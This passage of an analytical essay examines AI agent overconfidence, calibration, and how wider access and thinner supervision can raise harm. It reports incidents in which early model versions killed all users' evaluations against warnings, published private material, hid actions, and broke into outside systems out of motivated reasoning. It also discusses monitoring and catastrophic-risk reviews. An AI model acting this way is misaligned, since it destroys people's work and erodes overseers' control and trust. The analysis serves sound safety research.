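Some models report nearly the same confidence every time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested how well six leading models could identify a young author's writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and was slightly higher when it was wrong (a correlation of −.14 with being right). Claude Fable 5's averaged 68, with a correlation of +.12. Stated confidence was far more useful for identifying which model had produced it than for judging whether the answer was right. In the study that followed newly certified private pilots, by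 contrast, predictions correlated .50 with performance eight months after the test. That study measured performance with flight checks, so the comparison is loose.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models were most overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones. Any given test is easier for a stronger model, but if people give stronger agents harder work, overconfidence could stay about as large as before.

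*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) also supports this. Several models checked text for made-up claims, and the set of questions explained 58 percent of the variation in overconfidence in the main group of models, while the choice of model explained 15 percent. The paper also shows that recent models can still be very overconfident. GPT-6 Sol, which was outside the main group, put its confidence at 90 percent or more in 88 percent of its decisions, and those decisions included 69 percent of its errors.

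### Whether reliability keeps up with capability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contains the longest comparison over time. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each model five times on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Accuracy rose a good deal over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

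Calibration was one of the exceptions and improved noticeably in the newer models. Discrimination improved on the customer service tasks but not on the assistant tasks, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So the newer agents estimate more accurately how often they fail, but are often no better at predicting which tasks they will fail. The prediction that accidents fall "as self-knowledge improves" depends on the second ability at least as much as the first.

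Rabanser and colleagues also looked for something rather like a middle peak. If *p* is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed, their score for consistency on that task is

(2p − 1)²

Consistency is 1 when an agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. It mostly rose or fell steadily from the easiest tasks to the hardest, rather than showing the dip at medium difficulty that one might expect from this definition. This result concerns the difficulty of the tasks, not the strength of the models.

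Errors in a test can make agents look more overconfident than they are. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service test. An agent that confidently and correctly solves one of these tasks may be marked wrong because the answer key is faulty. Rabanser and colleagues dropped those tasks, and calibration improved markedly.

### Guessing at facts

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge from a firm that compares AI models, covers many more models. It measures how often a model guesses when it should have admitted that it didn't know. The firm calls this the hallucination rate and defines it as

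wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports October rates of 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon. These are all strong models, so capability alone doesn't determine how often a model guesses.

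A more capable successor doesn't reliably guess less, either. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index, but its guess rate was 59 percent against 50. Carbon scored 9 points higher than Argon and also guessed more. But The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that the rate dropped 38 percentage points from one Gemini model to its successor. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has a guess rate of only 8 percent. How much a model is set to reason before answering may also matter, since Carbon's rate was 4 percent at medium effort and 11 percent at high.

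The guess rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so it doesn't show how often a user would get a wrong answer. That can be calculated from the firm's other scores, including its net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones). The guess rate for Claude Fable 5.2, the share of correct answers for Claude Opus 5.5 and all the figures in the last column are calculated from those scores.

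| Model | Correct answers | Guess rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 4 or 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12 |

Claude Fable 5.2 seems to guess slightly more readily than Claude Opus 5.5, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it knows more. From the least to the most knowledgeable model, wrong answers rise and then fall, which looks like a killing zone. But the two least knowledgeable models come from Google and the two most knowledgeable from Anthropic, so the rise could reflect how the companies train their models.

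The choice of questions also affects the results. On an older version of the test, Argon's guess rate was 15 percent and GPT-6 Astra's was 51 percent, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The newer version dropped questions that had become too easy, and Argon's rate fell to 4 percent while GPT-6 Astra's hardly changed.

How often a model guesses at facts is only a partial guide to how recklessly it acts as an agent. A factual test takes one answer, and nothing happens if it is wrong. An agent can often look a fact up, test an idea or undo a step, so a wrong guess at a file's name may only produce an error message. And an agent that always admits what it doesn't know could still delete files without checking for a backup.

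Google's comparison of Carbon and Argon shows that a model can overstep its instructions less often but guess more often on factual questions. According to 杨 (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon 登顶全球智能指数榜首*, a Chinese news report on Carbon's release, Carbon went beyond users' requests 26 percent less often than Argon did, and set off nearly 80 percent fewer serious alerts for misaligned behavior in Google's internal coding work. But its guess rate on factual questions was almost three times as high as Argon's.

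### Whether training on outcomes teaches caution

Contrary to Craig's pattern, some would expect more capable agents to be more careful. Developers now train agents partly by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding success. An agent that takes a careless step, such as overwriting a file it needs later, loses the reward, and this happens a huge number of times during training. A private pilot can get away with a bad decision for years and conclude that it was a good one, but an agent in training gets a score for every attempt, so it should learn caution along with skill.

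Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models broke the rules of the customer service tasks much less often than older ones, and that each company's most capable model was also its most compliant. Models that reason before answering were generally more reliable than those that don't. Neither result shows that rewards for success were the cause, since developers also train models directly to follow rules.

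How much caution an agent learns should depend on what failure costs. Suppose success earns 1 point, failure loses *L* points and declining earns nothing. With a chance *p* of success, an attempt is worth p − L(1 − p) on average, so the agent gains by trying whenever

p > L / (1 + L)

If failure carries no penalty, the agent should attempt every task, however poor its chances. If the penalty for failure equals the reward for success, as in the contract experiment, it should attempt only tasks with a better than even chance of success. If success earns 1 point and failure loses 9, the chance should be better than 90 percent. Training that withholds reward for failure without penalizing it may teach an agent to be careful during a task, but it gives the agent no reason to decline one.

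That may be why reasoning models did no better in the study by Barkan and colleagues. The researchers had expected reasoning training to encourage realistic confidence, but on the longer software tasks the reasoning models were about as overconfident as the others, or more so. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites similar work by Lacombe and others, and describes experiments in which longer reasoning made models more overconfident, with accuracy falling sharply while confidence stayed high.

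Other kinds of training can make calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six models before and after instruction tuning, which turns a model that continues text into one that follows requests, and found that the tuning harmed calibration. The models also assigned up to 26 percent more confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user.

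The best evidence that outcomes can teach self-knowledge comes from an experiment that rewarded it directly. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household, that gave its chance of success at every step. After each task, the training scored those estimates against the result. The scoring followed a rule under which honesty pays best. One such rule fines an agent (*c* − 1)² if it succeeds and *c*² if it fails, where *c* is its stated chance. If the true chance is *p*, the average fine is

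p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The agent can't do anything about the last term by changing its estimate, so it does best by setting *c* equal to *p*.

The training cut the agent's calibration error, the average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate at that level of confidence, from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. If developers can narrow the gap this much in agents at any level of capability, overconfidence would depend on how they chose to train each agent and need not peak at a particular level.

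The agent mainly learned which tasks were too hard for it, and it could recognize them from the first step. It was worse at predicting when an attempt at a task it sometimes completes was about to fail. A middling agent would face this kind of task most often.

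## What happens as AI agents get harder tasks and less supervision

If harder flights and lost supervision explain the killing zone, the harm AI agents do should depend on what people let them do. An agent that does well gets harder tasks, more access and fewer checks. The harm can then grow even if each new model is more careful than the last and nobody is overconfident.

If Craig is right that misjudged ability causes the accidents, agents should have a single peak, which ends once they can tell which tasks they will fail. If wider permission causes the accidents, a new peak can follow each time people give agents more permissions, and the peaks will stop only when people stop doing so. Private pilots get one large increase in permissions, when they pass the practical test. Agents have no equivalent test, so their permissions can increase at any time and at any level of skill.

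Let *m* be the chance that an agent makes a destructive mistake on a task, *s* the share of those mistakes that a person or a monitoring program stops in time, and *D* the average damage done by the rest. Then

expected harm per task = m × (1 − s) × D

Harder tasks raise *m*, weaker supervision lowers *s*, and wider access raises *D*. If *s* falls from 90 to 50 percent, five times as many mistakes get through, so a new model would have to make 80 percent fewer mistakes to keep the harm the same.

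Here is an invented company that widens its agent's access twice:

| Period | What the agent can change | Mistakes per 10,000 tasks | Stopped in time | Damage per remaining mistake | Expected damage per 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One project's files | 50 | 80% | $100 | $1,000 |
| 2 | One project's files | 25 | 80% | $100 | $500 |
| 3 | Shared test servers | 20 | 60% | $1,000 | $8,000 |
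| 4 | Shared test servers | 10 | 60% | $1,000 | $4,000 |
| 5 | The customer database | 8 | 50% | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| 6 | The customer database | 4 | 50% | $10,000 | $20,000 |

From the first period to the last, the agent's mistakes fall by 92 percent, but expected damage rises twentyfold. It jumps each time the agent gets more access and falls while access stays the same, so a manager who looked only at periods 5 and 6 would conclude that the agent was getting safer.

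### How much people hand over

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use the company's AI models, including its coding agent, Claude Code. By default, Claude Code needs the user's approval for every action, but users can turn this off. According to Blockchain News, new users turned it off in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

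The two findings are compatible. Someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one and has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. Experienced users may therefore be supervising differently, not necessarily less. But interrupting works best against slow mistakes, such as an hour spent on the wrong design, and does little against a deletion that takes a second.

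Approving each action may not be much of a check either. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* reports that users approve 93 percent of permission requests. That would be fine if 93 percent of the requests were harmless, so judging how well approval works requires knowing how many harmful requests users approve.

Selection could also explain part of the change, because people who kept using the agent long enough to reach 750 sessions may have trusted it more from the start. As with pilots, researchers would have to follow the same people over time to find out.

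Anthropic found that the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, according to notes on the study at jc-aiwiki. The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases, which suggests that the growth came partly from users' increasing trust and not only from better models.

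In a text reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), Anthropic concluded that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. That seems to count against the idea that permission is outrunning skill. However, what models "can handle" is measured here by the difficulty of the tasks they can complete, which is little guide to the damage when they fail.

OpenAI's agents are completing more of the tasks its researchers give them, according to the company's own report, *Research acceleration* (2026), which The Rundown AI summarizes in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Between March and October, the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours.

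The agents probably improved, but researchers may also have learned which tasks to give them. OpenAI's task mix changed over the period, and success depends heavily on the type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If those were the only two types, raising the share of monitoring tasks from a quarter to a half would lift the overall success rate from about 39 to 52 percent, even if the agents stayed the same. A rising success rate therefore doesn't show that people are handing over harder work, and could even mean that they are handing over easier work.

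The amount of delegated work has clearly grown. OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. If the number of tasks also grew elevenfold while the share that agents failed to finish unaided fell from 77 to 54 percent, the number of unfinished tasks would rise nearly eightfold. Growth in the number of tasks can therefore easily outweigh an improvement in skill, although most of these failures would only waste some of a researcher's time.

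Anthropic reports a faster change in the kind of work its models do. It estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude, so the exact figure is doubtful, but only a very large error could account for the whole increase.

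### The mountain guide argument

Anthropic has used a version of the harder-flights explanation for one of its own models, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026. In the system card (a safety report that accompanies a model), Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, meaning roughly that it comes closest to behaving as the company intends. Anthropic also considers it likely to pose the greatest alignment-related risk of any model the company had released by then.

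The company reconciles the two claims by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs, and those guides can take them to more remote and dangerous parts of the mountain.

Anthropic gives three reasons why this pattern could apply to AI models. A more capable model can do more harm when it misunderstands a request or has bad aims. It often chooses methods that ordinary users find hard to follow, so they are less likely to notice a problem. And because it usually does well and can do useful work when given more access and less oversight, people are tempted to watch it less closely.

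Of these, only the temptation to watch less and allow more depends on what people let the model do. Greater capability and harder-to-follow methods would raise the danger even if the model's permissions stayed the same. If stronger models had worse incidents, that would therefore support the mountain guide argument, but it would not show that wider permissions caused them.

The first question is whether the model really was more careful. According to *Overview*, a web summary of the system card, destructive actions in Anthropic's tests fell from 25 percent two model generations earlier to 0.8 percent, about a 31-fold drop. If real use resembled the tests and supervision stayed the same, the expected harm per task would rise only if the average mistake became more than about 31 times as damaging.

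That is a high bar for access alone, but total harm also depends on how much people use agents. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median use among its researchers, measured by the text the agents produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. If one company had both the 31-fold improvement and the 56-fold growth, it would have about 1.8 times as many destructive actions as before. The two figures come from different companies and periods, so this is only an indication of scale.

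Anthropic also writes that it came to use Mythos Preview broadly, often with more access and less frequent human contact than earlier models had. It doesn't quantify the difference, so nobody can check whether the wider access outweighed the greater caution.

All the severe incidents that Anthropic observed involved early versions of Mythos Preview, which were already less prone to unwanted actions than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This is some evidence for the argument, which predicts serious incidents with a more careful model. Anthropic then trained the model further and saw nothing as severe from the final version. That may be because the company had probably used that version for less time, but it could also be the fall in incidents that follows a peak when the agent improves and its access stays the same.

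Newer models aren't always more careful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did slightly worse than Mythos Preview in tests of its behavior and still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects to the comparison with a guide. Climbers can stay off the mountain, but the institute thinks people in general are more like passengers on an airplane with AI as its engine. This fair point about consent doesn't affect the argument that skill can lead to more danger, but it does affect how much danger is acceptable, since the people at risk may never have agreed to it.

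Aviation offers a partial test of whether harder missions cancel out skill. Professional pilots who fly light aircraft for pleasure seem to lose only part of their safety advantage to riskier flying such as low aerobatics. The effect in the mountain guide argument is possible for AI agents, but we can only tell whether it has happened with data on both how cautious the agents are and how much access they have.

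### Accidents from more access than the task needed

Some incidents in the Mythos Preview system card involved a model hiding what it had done. Two others look more like ordinary accidents.

In one case, a researcher asked an early version of the model to end a single evaluation that was running on a server and no longer producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model ended all similar evaluations, including every other user's. Anthropic describes the lost jobs as costly.

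Ending a job is easy, but the accident was possible because the agent could also stop other people's jobs, which the task didn't require. If the agent was mistaken, it probably believed its command would affect only the one evaluation. Asking the researcher to confirm a list of affected jobs would have revealed the mistake, and letting the agent stop only that researcher's jobs would have limited the damage. A warning could also have helped, but only if the agent had heeded it.

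In the other accident, an early version was preparing code-related material for an Anthropic employee and posted it on a public page of the code-sharing site GitHub, although the employee hadn't wanted it published. The agent had permission to send things outside the company, and it may have assumed a web link was a convenient way to deliver them. The missing check was a person's approval before anything became public. Deleting the page afterwards would not remove any copies other people had already made.

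In a third case, people had misinformed the models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems at other organizations. The models were taking tests of hacking ability, with the usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, and nobody had made sure that the test environment was sealed off.

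These incidents were only partly accidental. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributes the three incidents it had found by then, and a related one in British government testing, to poor operational security, the models' motivated reasoning, and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The motivated reasoning resembles that of a pilot who misreads the weather partly because they want to get home. Checking the network would have prevented the harm regardless of the models' reasoning.

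Wider access contributed to all of these incidents, but task difficulty didn't clearly contribute to any of them. For pilots, harder flights are usually more dangerous, as with a long flight at night. But an agent with the wrong permissions can do great damage on a very simple task, so a company that checks agents only on difficult work would miss some of its largest risks.

### What to divide the incidents by

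A list of agent accidents has the same weakness as Craig's charts. It can grow because agents are becoming more reckless, people are using them more, or more people are reporting what went wrong. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, which independently evaluates AI models, plots incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how deceptive it was. This is useful for comparing incidents, but it doesn't show how many tasks went well for each one that didn't.

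Anthropic found three of the four break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work) from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It later found the fourth among transcripts that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million showed enough signs of internet access to need a closer look, and found the same four break-ins.

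| Denominator | Transcripts | Incidents | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity tests in the first search | 141,000 | 3 | 1 in 47,000 |
| Transcripts flagged in the wider search | 9.2 million | 4 | 1 in 2.3 million |
| All transcripts in the wider search | 481 million | 4 | 1 in 120 million |

The rates differ by a factor of about 2,500, even though they are based on almost the same incidents. The lowest rate is reassuring mainly because it includes a huge amount of activity in which a break-in was unlikely or impossible. The first search comes closest to measuring exposure, although it left out some tests in which Claude had internet access.

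Close calls are easier to measure because there are more of them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives figures from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026, and its real-time monitoring system had blocked about 0.002 percent of them, or at least 20,000. A blocked action could have led to a disaster or been a false alarm, so the block rate depends on both the system's sensitivity and how careful the agents are.

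The number of accidents is also less certain for agents than in aviation. A wrecked airplane is hard to overlook, but an agent can damage data that nobody opens for months. Anthropic's separate system for checking finished work flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Reviewing a random sample of the rest would help show how many accidents the system misses.

Tasks are the easiest denominator to understand, but one task may take two steps and another two thousand. Hours work less well for agents than for pilots, because a faster model does more in an hour and one person can run several agents at once. For destructive accidents, the best denominator is probably the number of actions that can't be undone, such as deleting data with no backup, sending an email or publishing a file. These actions are a bit like landings, which take up little of a flight but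 account for many of the accidents.

Counting such actions would also separate an agent's caution from the access people give it, as in this invented comparison:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Actions that can't be undone | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Accidents | 10 | 20 |
| Accidents per 100,000 tasks | 10 | 20 |
| Accidents per 1,000 actions that can't be undone | 10 | 2 |

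The newer model causes one-fifth as many accidents per irreversible action, but twice as many overall because people let it take ten times as many of those actions. If real agents showed this pattern, that would strongly support the explanation based on harder missions. If accidents per irreversible action rose instead, either the agents would be getting less careful or the actions would be getting harder to judge.

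Companies would have to decide which actions count, since deleting a file is permanent on one computer but easy to reverse on another that keeps old versions. But they already log what their agents do, so this denominator should be easier to collect than the number of hours private pilots fly. Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data and let them report incidents, which would at least allow someone else to check the figures.

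### Whether a middling agent could cause a catastrophe

None of these accidents was close to a catastrophe. But the damage an agent can do depends on its access, and people can give wide access to an agent of any ability. Taking down everyone's evaluations didn't require a brilliant model. A moderately competent agent might do enormous harm by mistake if it could alter the only copy of a hospital's records or send a software update to millions of machines.

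People would have to trust an AI agent before giving it harder tasks with less supervision, and good experiences could lead them to. Suppose an agent makes one destructive mistake in every 10,000 irreversible actions. An organization that lets it take 100 such actions has a 99 percent chance of seeing no accident. If 1,000 organizations do the same, there will be about ten accidents among them, but most will have no reason to limit the agent's access. Copies of one model also share flaws in a way that private pilots don't, so a single flaw could cause accidents everywhere the copies work at about the same time.

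The people who run the most dangerous systems are usually slow to hand over control, and they tend to keep backups and require more than one approval. They would never give control to a clearly incompetent agent. The greatest risk of accidental catastrophe may therefore come from agents that are capable enough to be trusted with control but not capable enough to use it safely. That level of capability depends on how much people require of an agent before they trust it, so there is no fixed level above which models are safe.

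METR's estimate of catastrophic risk is reassuring, but it mostly concerns a different danger. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that its models, as of July 2026, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behavior that their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

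The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Limited capability is a good reason not to expect catastrophe from a model that would have to get past defenses by itself, perhaps through weeks of hidden work. It is a much weaker reason when people have already given the model the access it would need, and a lack of skill may then even make an accident more likely. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. This makes sense for accidents too, because good monitoring after the fact can limit reversible harm but comes too late to prevent irreversible harm.

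This reassurance may not last, even for deliberate harm. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had already found in its June report that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a task that would take people weeks. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated R&D was also low for the July models, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

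If capability keeps rising, a low estimate of catastrophic risk will have to depend more on safeguards and alignment training, which METR's reviewers found less convincing. The most dependable safeguards against accidents work however careful the agent is, such as backups it can't reach and a second person's approval for anything permanent. Removing them to save time would widen the harm an agent could do, the same kind of change that caused the jumps in the invented company's damage.
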